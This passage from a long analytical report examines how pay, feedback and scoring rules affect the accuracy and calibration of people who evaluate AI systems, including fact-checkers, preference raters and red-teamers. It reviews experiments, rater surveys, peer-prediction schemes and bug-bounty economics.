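These flaws do not fully explain why the bonus had so little effect. For a worker who is right 67% of the time, getting a given rating right rather than wrong raises her chance of the bonus over 25 ratings by about eight percentage points. That increase is worth about five minutes' pay, and workers took about four minutes per rating, so the average incentive was fairly generous. A more likely explanation is that workers couldn't turn the extra effort into better verdicts.

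Practice seems to have helped more than money. In a later round with workers from the same pool, unassisted accuracy on the difficult sentences was 74.1%, although this may partly be because weaker workers had dropped out. Quotations no longer improved accuracy, and the full AI output, including its stated confidence, reduced it to 70.0%. A display that helps new evaluators may therefore fail to help the same people a few months later, or make them less accurate.

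The workers also rated their confidence on a four-point scale, but Jain and colleagues left those ratings out of their analysis. The experiment is good evidence about accuracy and over-reliance, but it doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone better calibrated.

### Higher stakes in a maze

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that higher pay reduced over-reliance. They asked 114 people to find the exits of difficult mazes with help from a simulated AI. Half saw only the exit the AI chose, and the other half also saw its route highlighted. Everyone earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, in random order.

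People accepted fewer wrong answers when 50 cents was at stake than when 1 cent was. The estimated effect in the researchers' statistical model was 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). The units appear to be log-odds, which would make the odds of accepting a wrong answer about two and a half times as high for 1 cent as for 50. The highlighted route had a much larger effect, 2.47 on the same scale.

A highlighted route helps because a wrong route goes through a wall, so anyone who follows it far enough will see the mistake without having to solve the maze. In another experiment, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Written directions such as "left, left, up" contained the same information as the highlighted route but were tedious to follow, and they reduced over-reliance no more than showing only the chosen exit.

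The effort model predicts these results fairly well. Suppose a person values the effort of checking a route at 5 cents. Checking is never worthwhile for a reward of 1 cent, but for 50 cents it is worthwhile if it raises her chance of being right by more than ten percentage points, which it easily does when the AI is often wrong. Making the route easier to check has the same effect as raising the reward.

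Fact-checkers often can't get such a clear answer by working harder. A search may turn up sources that disagree, or that nearly support the sentence but leave out an important qualification. After ten more minutes, the evaluator may be no closer to knowing whether the AI was right. In the model, a fixed amount of effort gives her a chance P_H of being right. On a difficult factual claim, P_H may be barely higher than her chance after a quick look, and a bigger reward does not change that. The Nairobi students had the same problem with the base-rate questions.

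The payments also differed. In the maze experiment, each caught mistake was worth 50 cents, whatever happened on the other mazes. The DeepMind workers had to reach a threshold over a whole session, without learning along the way whether they were close. The maze experiment also offered the same people 50 cents on some mazes and almost nothing on others. Some may have saved their effort for the mazes that paid well, which would exaggerate the benefit an employer could expect from raising everyone's pay.

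An employer could test these explanations by paying fact-checkers for each correct rating and giving them both claims that a single reliable source can settle and claims with conflicting evidence. If the maze result carries over, the payment should reduce over-reliance on the AI more for the first kind of claim.

### Pay combined with feedback

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, taken from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation each time.

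In their third study, 450 online participants each solved seven puzzles, six with the chatbot and one without it. About half received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. The others got no bonus and no feedback.

| Accuracy | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
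| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Bonuses and feedback together clearly improved people's answers. Among people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, the share who rejected its answer rose from 20% to 42%. People also became slightly more likely to accept its correct answers, so they were not just becoming more suspicious of it overall.

Much of the improvement, however, had nothing to do with the chatbot, since accuracy rose by 22 points even on the puzzle that people solved without it. In the group with bonuses and feedback, accuracy was still 19 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than on that puzzle. In the other group, it was 12 points lower. These comparisons are imprecise because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, but they provide no evidence that the chatbot's errors did less damage when people had money at stake. Those who used the chatbot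 still did far better when it was right than when it was wrong.

The experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback. Feedback was probably important, because someone who learns that her obvious answer was wrong has good reason to distrust the next obvious answer, whether it comes from her or from a chatbot. Evaluators are rarely corrected so quickly. Participants with money at stake also had more reason to look up answers elsewhere, although the researchers had told them not to.

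Confidence changed much less than accuracy. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 before getting feedback on it. On puzzles where the chatbot was available, confidence averaged 82%. It was lower in the group with bonuses and feedback, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). Accuracy on the same puzzles was 63.3% with bonuses and feedback and 49.6% without. If both groups' confidence was close to the overall average, overconfidence fell from about 33 points to 19, mostly because the answers improved. Rewards for exam predictions had reduced students' overconfidence in much the same way.

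Resolution was poor too. People were 38% accurate when the chatbot was wrong and 74% accurate when it was right, but they were about equally confident in both cases. Overall, though, a ten-point increase in confidence was associated with 22% higher odds of being right. An employer could therefore learn something from these ratings, but would get very little warning when the chatbot had misled people.

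The chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than a current model would be on such puzzles. People used to reliable assistants may have had good reason to trust it at first. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when an assistant fails than of how often people over-rely on AI at work.

### How AI help changes people's confidence

Shaw and Nave's first study tested 359 people in a laboratory, some with access to the chatbot and some without. Nobody received a bonus for correct answers. Those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right and rated their overall confidence at 65.3%. Those with it got about 51% right, averaged across the chatbot's right and wrong answers, but rated their confidence at 77.0%. Access to the chatbot raised confidence by about 12 percentage points and accuracy by only about five. Participants who received more wrong answers from it were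 not significantly less confident.

Koch describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, in which people solved logic problems from the US law school admission test. In the first, people with help from a language model scored about three points above the usual level for the test but overestimated their scores by about four points. An evaluator with an AI assistant could similarly become more accurate and still need someone to correct her confidence.

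Weak performers usually overestimate themselves more than strong ones do. Fernandes and colleagues also found that this difference shrank or disappeared when people had AI help. Koch takes this as evidence that people judge their own ability by the quality of what they produce with the AI. The statistical explanation of the Dunning–Kruger pattern could also account for the result. If the AI helps weak performers most, everyone's true scores move closer together, and so do their errors in self-assessment, even if weak performers have gained no insight into their ability.

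In a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues, which Koch also reviews, people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that the AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback reduced it but did not eliminate it. If an employer switches the assistant off for some items to get independent judgments, evaluators who have been working with a very confident assistant may therefore remain overconfident.

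Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations can also inflate confidence, but some explanations help. Koch cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations showed people where the model's reasoning differed from theirs. This improved people's knowledge of their own abilities and their decisions about when to delegate. A highlighted route that passes through a wall is an extreme example of an explanation that exposes a mistake.

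The experiments on pay do not show whether rewarding accurate confidence would correct what people absorb from an assistant. Holstein, Jain, Vasconcelos, Shaw and their colleagues all paid participants for correct answers, so participants had no financial reason to reconsider how sure they were.

Not everyone trusts AI too readily. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI partners. On some questions, each team had to agree on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI systems. The teams did not adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of cases and were misled by a wrong one in only 1.7%. These players knew the game well, had already chosen an answer and could see how their AI partners performed over many questions. The researchers did not vary the rewards, so they could not tell how much the competition contributed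 to these results.

When one of the AI systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. When a team and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence predicted which of them was right barely better than chance. An evaluator who consults a second assistant to check her verdict may therefore become more confident in a mistaken verdict, especially if both assistants tend to make the same errors as she does.

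## How preference raters and red-teamers are paid and checked

Participants in the experiments on AI assistance usually knew in advance what a right answer would earn them, but people who judge AI systems for a living often don't. Preference raters compare or score a model's outputs so that developers can train the model on what people prefer (RLHF). Red-teamers try to find harmful or unintended behaviour in an AI system before others do. Employers give both groups some reason to be accurate, but very little reason to say how sure they are.

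### Wages, task rates and suspensions

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, is a survey of 160 people in the United States who rate, train and test AI systems, mostly for outsourcing firms. In mid-2025, respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week. The two groups found respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints are probably overrepresented. The survey is therefore better evidence of what arrangements exist than of how common they are.

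Specialists can earn far more. In October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys up to $400 an hour to train and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed rates for legal, medical and financial work from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. These are advertised rates, and workers may earn less if tasks are scarce. Two thirds of respondents to the union survey spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for work, and only 30% said their employer paid them for it.

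Online platforms often pay by the task. According to Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, crowdworkers are paid only if the client approves the work. Suppose a task pays $1.25 and takes a rater ten minutes to do carefully or five to do hastily. If the client approves everything, careful work earns $7.50 an hour and hasty work earns $15. Hasty work therefore pays better than fully approved careful work unless the client rejects at least half of it.

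Hourly pay removes this temptation only if the employer pays for the time the work takes. One worker for the outsourcing firm Telus said they had five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, and that anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. More than half of the workers in the union survey who had to meet time estimates said the estimates were often too short for accurate work.

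Neither kind of pay rises when a rating is right. For many raters, the main accuracy incentive is the risk of losing the job. In the union survey, 31% had been suspended, usually without pay, and only 14% thought their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. Higher wages don't necessarily come with clearer standards. For *High pay, chaotic scheduling*, Bitter (2026) interviewed four contractors who trained AI for Google through Uber. They earned more than they had in similar jobs, but the reporting describes opaque dismissals.

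Fear of suspension may well make raters try harder, but a rater who never learns which of her ratings a checker marked wrong can't find out where she is overconfident. One worker in the union survey asked how anyone could improve without knowing why their work was rejected.

### Skips, ties and strength of preference

A rater who skips an item tells her employer something about her confidence. Until December 2024, contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini could skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or maths. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes new guidance telling them not to skip these prompts, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the subject. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the item to someone better qualified.

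Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help it measure how well its systems work. This reply is fair if the form has separate questions about style and accuracy, because a doctor can tell whether an answer about contract law is readable. It is less convincing if the rater makes an overall choice between two answers, because a rater who can't check the law has little except style to judge. Her note is a crude confidence judgment, and it helps only if the people who use the ratings also use the notes. Google did not say what happens to the notes.

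Raters also skip tasks for reasons other than doubt. Over 60% of the workers whose tasks had time estimates skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the estimate was too short. An employer who sees a skip therefore can't tell whether the rater was unsure or short of time.

Forms for comparing two answers raise a similar problem with ties. If a rater has to choose and sees no difference, she picks at random, and her choice looks like any other rating. One way to deal with this, described in Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama 2 models, is to require raters to pick one response and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta used these ratings to set how far apart its reward model should score the two responses.

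The ratings were informative, since Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted the rater's choice about 81% of the time when she had called one response significantly better, and about 55% when she had used the last category. Still, strength of preference is different from confidence. A rater can be certain that one answer is slightly better, or suspect that one is much better while doubting that she has understood the code. The last category covers both raters who were sure the two answers were nearly equal and raters who could not judge them. None of the categories is a probability, so Meta could not have used them to measure calibration.

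### How often raters disagree

OpenAI reported in 2022 that the raters for its InstructGPT models agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic reported the same year that its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. These figures are several years old, and companies have since hired more specialists. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets.

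We can't easily tell how often raters are wrong from how often they disagree. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of comparisons. If every comparison had one right answer and the raters made mistakes independently and equally often, each would be right about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. But they would also agree about 73% of the time if neither made mistakes and, on every comparison, 84% of people preferred one answer and 16% preferred the other.

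In the first case, a rater who is 95% sure of her choices is overconfident. In the second, no answer is right or wrong, so her confidence can't be calibrated or miscalibrated unless the employer asks her to predict what other people will choose. Real preference data includes both kinds of case. Raters may reasonably differ about which of two poems is better, while one of two programs may not run.

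Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as someone who gives her considered preference on some items and picks at random on the rest. They propose checking whether she is consistent with herself, which doesn't require a trusted answer. In the simplest version, a company could show her the same comparison twice. If she considers 80% of items properly and always gives the same answer when she does, she should repeat her choice about 82% of the time, compared with 100% for a fully attentive rater and 50% for someone who always picks at random.

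The check works less well for near-ties, because even an attentive rater may change her mind. It also can't detect consistent mistakes. A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice each time, even when that answer is worse. She may also feel very sure of her choices, because it is easy to tell which answer is longer.

### Gold items and bonuses

Gold items can reveal such a mistake. One Telus worker said his employer scored raters weekly on quality-control tasks. A GlobalLogic worker said raters were expected to reach 97% accuracy with guidelines that did not cover the range of answers they saw.

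Some evidence suggests that tying payment to a trusted answer can improve accuracy. In 2011, Harris asked crowdworkers to judge how well résumés fitted a job, and rewarded them for agreeing with an experienced recruiter or penalized them for disagreeing. The incentives made the workers more accurate, and bonuses worked best. But human resources has accepted experts, and matching an expert's judgment is a clearer goal than choosing the better chatbot reply.

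*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a preference rater who receives a base payment, plus a bonus if she does well enough on the gold items. A longer test would quickly remove most of the luck from the result if her effort stayed the same, but she can adjust her effort to the test. With a hundred gold items rather than ten, a careful rater would be almost certain to pass, so she can relax until she is just above the pass mark, where luck matters again.

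Liu and colleagues prove that the employer's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n gold items. Going from 25 items to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. *How Humans Help LLMs*, by largely the same researchers, shows that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n if pay rises steadily with measured quality, so the same increase in gold items would reduce it by a factor of 4. Under steadily rising pay, raters have no pass mark to aim just above. DeepMind's fact-checking bonus also had a pass mark. Both results are for large numbers of items, so the factors are only a rough guide for tests of 25 to 100 items.

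The gold items must have clear answers. They must also look like ordinary work, or raters will be careful only when they recognise a test. To find suitable items, Liu and colleagues selected the comparisons for which a reward model's predictions were most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the most confident tenth of predictions matched the human choice more than 90% of the time.

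The researchers then recruited 90 raters through the online study platform Prolific. Some of the checks were gold items chosen in this way, and others were obvious instructions such as "Please select the first option". On ordinary items, the gap in accuracy between raters who passed every check and raters who failed at least one was larger with the realistic gold items. The researchers take this as a sign that such items influence raters' behaviour more.

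The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. People who are good at comparing answers will do well on both gold and ordinary items, whether or not the gold items make anyone work harder. The result is good evidence that realistic checks identify better raters. To measure how much the bonus improved their work, the researchers would have needed to compare them with raters who couldn't earn one.

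If a reward model used to choose gold items scores long answers too highly, it may assign high confidence to some comparisons that it gets wrong. The employer would then penalise raters for correcting the error they were hired to find. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review the items first, which would catch some of these cases.

Gold items with obvious answers are also a poor test of calibration. A rater might be right on 98% of them and feel 95% sure, which makes her look slightly underconfident, yet she could still be far too confident when choosing between two fluent answers to a difficult medical question. Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of raters' choices but not their confidence, so the experiment can't show whether raters knew which choices were doubtful.

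### Paying raters to agree with each other

Gold items are expensive because someone has to establish the answers. Comparing raters with each other is cheaper. Suppose a rater earns a 10-cent bonus whenever her choice matches that of another randomly chosen rater. She prefers answer A but expects 70% of her peers to choose B. She would then earn 3 cents on average by choosing A and 7 cents by choosing B.

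The bonus pays the rater to predict the majority rather than report her own preference, even if she is an expert who has noticed an error in B that most people will miss. If every rater reasons this way, agreement rises while the ratings become less informative. An employer who measures quality by agreement would see an improvement.

The bonus does the most damage on hard items, where a knowledgeable minority would be most useful. It does less damage on easy items. If A contains an obvious mistake, a rater who notices it will expect her peers to notice it too, so the honest choice also pays best.

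Employers can create the same incentive without a bonus by having raters mark each other's work. A former worker on the platform Outlier told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters without business expertise had marked down a business expert's answers. Managers sometimes told workers to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing. A rater in that position soon learns to give the answer her reviewers expect.

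Scoring raters on agreement also affects what their stated confidence means. If the employer asks the rater how sure she is and scores her against the majority, she should report 70% for B. That number could be perfectly calibrated as a prediction of her peers' choices, even though she thinks B is the worse answer.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Economists and computer scientists have designed payments to remove this pull towards the majority. They call the approach peer prediction, because it uses the answers of a rater's peers in place of a trusted answer. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed the best-known version. Each rater gives her own answer and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer scores well if it is more common than raters predicted, even if it is in the minority.

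To see why this helps, suppose raters think there is a one in three chance that 40% of them prefer A, and a two in three chance that only 10% do. Before reading the answers, a rater expects 20% to prefer A. If she then prefers A herself, she has some evidence that others will too, and her estimate rises to 30%. A rater who prefers B lowers his estimate to 17.5%.

Prelec's score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share (a geometric average). If everyone else answers honestly, the scores are:

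| Raters who prefer A | Average prediction for A | Score for choosing A | Score for choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | 0.61 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 18% | −0.61 | 0.10 |

The rater who prefers A now thinks there is a two in three chance that she is in the first row. Choosing A gives her an average score of about 0.20, and choosing B about −0.13, so she does best by telling the truth even though she still expects 70% of her peers to choose B. The rater who prefers B also does best by choosing B. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares, so raters have a reason to predict honestly too.

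The method depends on demanding assumptions. It needs many raters who start with the same beliefs about how answers are likely to be distributed, and each must expect the others to be honest. Raters also have to make an extra prediction for every comparison, which takes time and money.

Even if it works perfectly, Prelec's method pays raters for being sincere, not for being correct. A rater who honestly prefers a polished answer with an invented citation earns the most by saying so. The payment could encourage a rater who hides her view to fit in to report it honestly, but it gives an overconfident rater no information about her mistakes.

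A simpler version, the peer truth serum, pays raters for agreeing, and pays more when the answer they agree on is usually rare. If A's usual share is 20% and B's is 80%, the bonus for a match could be one unit divided by the chosen answer's usual share. The rater who expects 30% of her peers to choose A would then earn an average of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 units for choosing A and 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 for choosing B. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports experiments in which this bonus corrected biases that many workers shared, with gains in accuracy of up to 80%. Correcting shared bias would be valuable because hiring more raters with the same bias doesn't remove it.

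### Experiments on peer prediction

In 2011, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared many social and financial incentives for Mechanical Turk workers answering questions about a website's content. Most had weak effects. Workers were more accurate when they had money at stake and had to think about how their peers would answer, as when they were paid by Prelec's method or could lose money for disagreeing with others.

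Few crowdworkers are likely to have worked out the mathematics of Prelec's method from a short description. More plausibly, thinking about other people's answers made them reread the page more carefully. The questions had right answers, so a worker who looked harder would usually also agree with her peers more often. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that punishing disagreement would improve preference ratings, where a careful rater may have good reason to disagree. It also measured accuracy, not whether workers knew which answers to doubt.

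Peer prediction may make people less truthful when they can see exactly how it pays. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which crowdworkers played a simple peer-prediction game many times and saw what each combination of reports would earn. They were less truthful than people who had no incentive to tell the truth. They could earn more by all giving the same uninformative report than by being honest, and many learned to do so. Similarly, Danz and colleagues found that people misreported more often when they saw the payoffs of a proper scoring rule.

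Telling the truth took no effort in Gao and colleagues' game, so the game did not test whether payment gets people to put in effort. A real rater has to read two long answers before she has an honest opinion to report. Payment might get her to read them, which could be worth some loss of honesty. But raters who work together for months and share tips online have more opportunity than the crowdworkers in the game to agree on an easy strategy, such as always choosing the first answer.

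Evidence on harder judgments is no more encouraging. The same review describes a 2020 attempt to use peer prediction for long-term forecasts, in which every group of crowdworkers had a larger average error than random guessing. With forecasts that poor, the study could not have shown much benefit from any payment scheme.

*Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts peer prediction to pairwise comparisons, the form most preference ratings take. A rater who chooses A over B gets a bonus if one peer ranks a third answer above B, and a penalty if another peer ranks it above A. The idea is that if most people find A better than B, the third answer is more likely to beat B than to beat A. A rater who prefers A therefore earns more on average by saying so, if the others also report honestly.

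The researchers tested this payment on existing data about people's preferences in sushi and music. The test shows that real preferences have roughly the pattern the payment needs. It can't show how raters would behave if they were paid this way, because the people in those datasets had already given their answers.

### Paying red-teamers for what they find

Red-teamers can earn a wage, a contest prize or a bounty, which is a payment for each problem they report that the company accepts. Suppose the bounty is $1,000 and a red-teamer values the effort of writing a report at $50. If the chance of acceptance is q, a report earns her an average of 1,000q − 50 dollars, net of her effort, so she gains on average from submitting whenever q is above 5%.

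She should therefore send in a report that she thinks has a 10% chance, for an expected gain of $50. She may know that the company will probably reject it, so sending it isn't a sign of overconfidence. It is worth sending because she loses little if it's rejected, just as a small penalty for wrong answers makes guessing worthwhile on a test. But if each review costs the company $200 and 6% of reports are good, it spends about $3,300 on reviews for every report it accepts, plus the bounty.

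Ordinary software security has a real case close to this threshold. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used software project curl, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of the reports to its bug bounty programme that year had described genuine vulnerabilities. Many of the others were AI-written and took people a long time to check. The project stopped paying bounties in early 2026. Some submitters may have believed their reports, so we can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether they were overconfident or gambling with little to lose.

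Overconfidence makes the problem worse. A red-teamer who gives her report a 20% chance of acceptance expects to gain $150. If the true chance is 3%, she loses $20 on average. She would eventually notice that the company rejects nearly everything she sends, but without explanations she couldn't tell whether a reported behaviour was harmless, already known or too hard to reproduce.

Bounties for AI systems often set a much higher bar. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to defeat its safeguards on a set of ten biology and chemistry questions using a single method. It could give smaller awards for partial success at its discretion. A red-teamer who has defeated the safeguards on six questions must decide whether to report the partial result for an uncertain award or keep working towards the full prize. If she keeps working, the company may never learn about the weakness, or will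 learn about it later.

Bounties that pay more for serious problems also give people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a moderate problem earns $1,000 and a severe one $5,000, and the company corrects any rating it thinks is too high without penalizing the red-teamer. A red-teamer who sees a 20% chance that her finding is severe then loses nothing by calling it severe, so her rating reflects the payment she would like much more than how serious she believes the problem is.

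Pay that depends on success can be harsher when the worker can't choose the task. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about test sessions that lasted up to two hours and paid nothing unless the worker got the model to fail. A red-teamer with ten minutes left in such a session has a strong incentive to submit a borderline failure as a clear one. She would earn nothing for reporting that the model handled everything she tried, although her employer might find that useful.

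### When nobody finds anything

Companies use red-teaming partly to decide whether a system is safe enough to release, so they need to know how confident to be when a search finds nothing. Bounties are badly suited to this because they pay only for flaws found. Suppose a red-teamer finds nothing in 20 hours of testing and thinks there is a 60% chance that the system has no serious flaw. She earns nothing whether she reports 60%, reports 99% or gives no estimate. If she hopes for more work, she may even prefer to hint that flaws remain.

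When a red-teamer reports no flaws, the company can't tell how much that means unless it knows how hard she looked. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a competent red-teamer who works for 20 hours has a 60% chance of finding it. If she does the work and reports nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 29%. If there is only a 25% chance that she did the work, it falls only to 46%.

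Paying per finding also affects how long people look. For a $15,000 prize, a red-teamer whose time is worth $50 an hour should stop once her chance of success in the next hour falls below 1 in 300. She will give up earliest on systems that seem well defended, so those systems get the fewest hours of testing, even though they are where the company needs the most hours to support a claim of safety.

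Contests on a company's own platform solve part of this problem, because the organisers can record failed attempts. In a 2025 competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. But one attempt may take seconds, and people try many variations of the same idea, so this rate is a poor guide to the chance that a bounty programme would accept a carefully prepared report.

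Anthropic reports that before February 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one method that would get past a prototype safeguard on ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. It then opened a revised version to the public, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it over about a week. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a single general method.

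The second result doesn't prove that the first search was careless, because the questions and participants were different and the revised safeguard blocked fewer harmless requests, which may have made it easier to defeat. But a company that had treated the first 3,000 hours as near proof of safety would have learned little about how well the next version would resist attacks.

Anthropic paid the four successful participants $55,000 in total. Averaged over the hours that all participants spent, that is about $15 an hour, the same as the median wage in the union survey, but the other 335 people received nothing. Many of them presumably formed some view of how strong the safeguard was, and the prizes gave them no reason to share it.

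Wages avoid this problem, since a salaried red-teamer gets paid whether or not she finds a flaw, but they don't reward calibrated confidence either. If she knows that her managers want to release the system, she may feel pressure to sound reassuring, much as people in Tetlock's experiments moved towards their audience's known views. If she expects blame for any flaw that appears later, she may protect herself by never sounding sure.

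The published results from Anthropic and Gray Swan include hours, attempts and successes. They don't include red-teamers' estimates of the probability that a system was safe, so we can't tell from them whether such estimates would have been calibrated.

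## Designing pay, feedback and abstention for evaluators

Suppose an employer has twelve raters who mark an AI system's answers right or wrong and record their confidence in each verdict. One is the evaluator who writes 90% every time and is right 70% of the time. The employer suspects that the others are overconfident too and is considering a bonus. Bonuses have mostly failed to fix overconfidence, so it makes sense to find the cause first. Researchers have tested few remedies on people who judge AI systems, and much of the useful evidence comes from forecasters, students and crowd workers.

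### Measuring the team on gold items

The employer can start by mixing gold items into the ordinary work. A random sample of the team's usual answers, checked by specialists, would make good gold items because they would be as hard as the ordinary work and look the same. The experiment on preference raters supports using such realistic items.

The evaluator gets 35 of 50 gold items right. The 95% margin of error around her score of 70% is:

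1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.13

Her true accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 83%, so she is overconfident by somewhere between 7 and 33 points. With 400 gold items, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points. At two gold items per working day, 50 items take five weeks and 400 take 40.

Individual bonuses based on 50 items are therefore partly a lottery. If the employer pays a bonus to everyone who gets at least 75% right, chance has these effects:

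| Gold items | Margin of error at 70% accuracy | Chance that a rater who is truly 70% accurate wins | Chance that a rater who is truly 80% accurate misses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 points | 22% | 19% |
| 400 | 4.5 points | 2% | 0.5% |

Ranking the raters has the same problem. If all twelve had a 70% chance of being right on each item, the best and worst scores on 50 items would still typically differ by about 21 percentage points.

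The team average is much more precise. Twelve raters with 50 items each give 600 verdicts and a margin of under 4 points, as long as they see mostly different items. If everyone saw the same 50, an unusually hard batch would lower all twelve scores together. Five weeks is enough to learn whether the team is overconfident, but not which rater is the most overconfident.

The employer can check resolution by comparing each rater's accuracy on the half of the items she felt more confident about with her accuracy on the other half. The margin of error on that difference is about 25 points for one rater with 50 items, and about 7 points when the difference is averaged over the team.

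All of this requires items with a right answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings, especially on questions of values, are answers people construct on the spot rather than settled opinions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. A gold answer to such a prompt depends heavily on whose ratings the employer keeps. Expert checks have a similar weakness because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a careful rater may legitimately disagree with the expert. For items without a clear right answer, the employer could instead score how well raters predict their colleagues' choices.

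### Finding the cause

Overconfidence can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another:

| Cause | Signs | Remedy | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad payment rule | A false report earns more than an honest one, as with bonuses for agreeing with peers | Change the rule | Other tasks, and arithmetic |
| Little effort | Hasty work; different verdicts when the same item comes back | Allow more time; pay for each right gold item | Other tasks, such as mazes; a session bonus for fact-checkers of AI text had no clear effect |
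| Dishonest reporting | Confidence falls when managers can't see it | Make doubt safe to admit; use a proper scoring rule | Other tasks |
| Missing knowledge | Mistakes cluster in one subject, and extra time doesn't help | Send those items to specialists; show search results and quotations without an AI verdict | Tested on evaluators for quotations, though the benefit faded with practice; other tasks for the rest |
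| Misleading cues | Confidence rises with length or polish, but accuracy doesn't | Shorten the explanations; give feedback | Tested on evaluators for the effect of length; other tasks for feedback |

The payment rule is the easiest thing to check because the check requires no data. The employer can imagine a rater who believes she is 70% likely to be right, then calculate what she would expect to earn by reporting 70%, 90% and 100%. If reporting 70% doesn't earn the most, the employer needs to change the rule before changing anything else.

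Small trials can help separate the other causes. The employer could give six randomly chosen raters twice as long for each answer. With 300 gold verdicts from each half of the team, a difference in accuracy would have to exceed about 7 percentage points to be distinguished from chance. If extra time helps, the raters were hurrying; otherwise, they probably lack knowledge or are relying on the wrong cues. To test for misleading cues, the employer could write plain and polished versions of the same answer and show them to different raters.

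Honesty is harder to test, because nobody can see what a rater privately believes. The employer could promise half the team that only an outside analyst will see their confidence ratings, and keep the promise. If those ratings fall, the team had been overstating some of its confidence to impress others. These trials follow from the laboratory findings, but it is uncertain how well they would work on a real team.

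### What a confidence bonus is worth

If dishonest reporting turns out to be the problem, the employer could pay up to £1 for each checked confidence judgment under the quadratic scoring rule. With 20 checked items a month, a rater who is right 70% of the time would earn £15.80 on average if she reports 70% confidence and £15.00 if she reports 90%, so exaggerating would cost her 80 pence a month.

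She would have trouble noticing the loss. If she writes 90%, luck alone moves her monthly payment up or down by about £1.64 (one standard deviation). In about one month in four, she would earn at least as much by writing 90% as by writing 70%. Paying ten times as much would raise the cost of exaggerating to £8 but also multiply the effect of luck by ten.

The bonus may still be useful for showing raters that the employer wants honest confidence reports. The experiments with coloured urns suggest telling raters that honesty pays best but leaving out the payoff figures. The work on gold items suggests a payment that rises steadily with the score instead of one that depends on reaching a pass mark. Both recommendations come from other tasks or from theory. Raters who already report the confidence they feel need something other than a bonus.

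### Feedback and training

Weather forecasters can be very well calibrated. The Behavioural Insights Team, a behavioural science consultancy, describes a comparison by Morgan (2014) between forecasters and nine doctors who made over 1,500 judgments about pneumonia. When the forecasters gave an 80% chance of rain, it rained about 80% of the time. When the doctors were 80% sure of pneumonia, they were right about 20% of the time. The consultancy attributes the difference to feedback, which forecasters get within hours. That is plausible, but doctors also have good reason to err on the side of suspecting a dangerous illness, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback.

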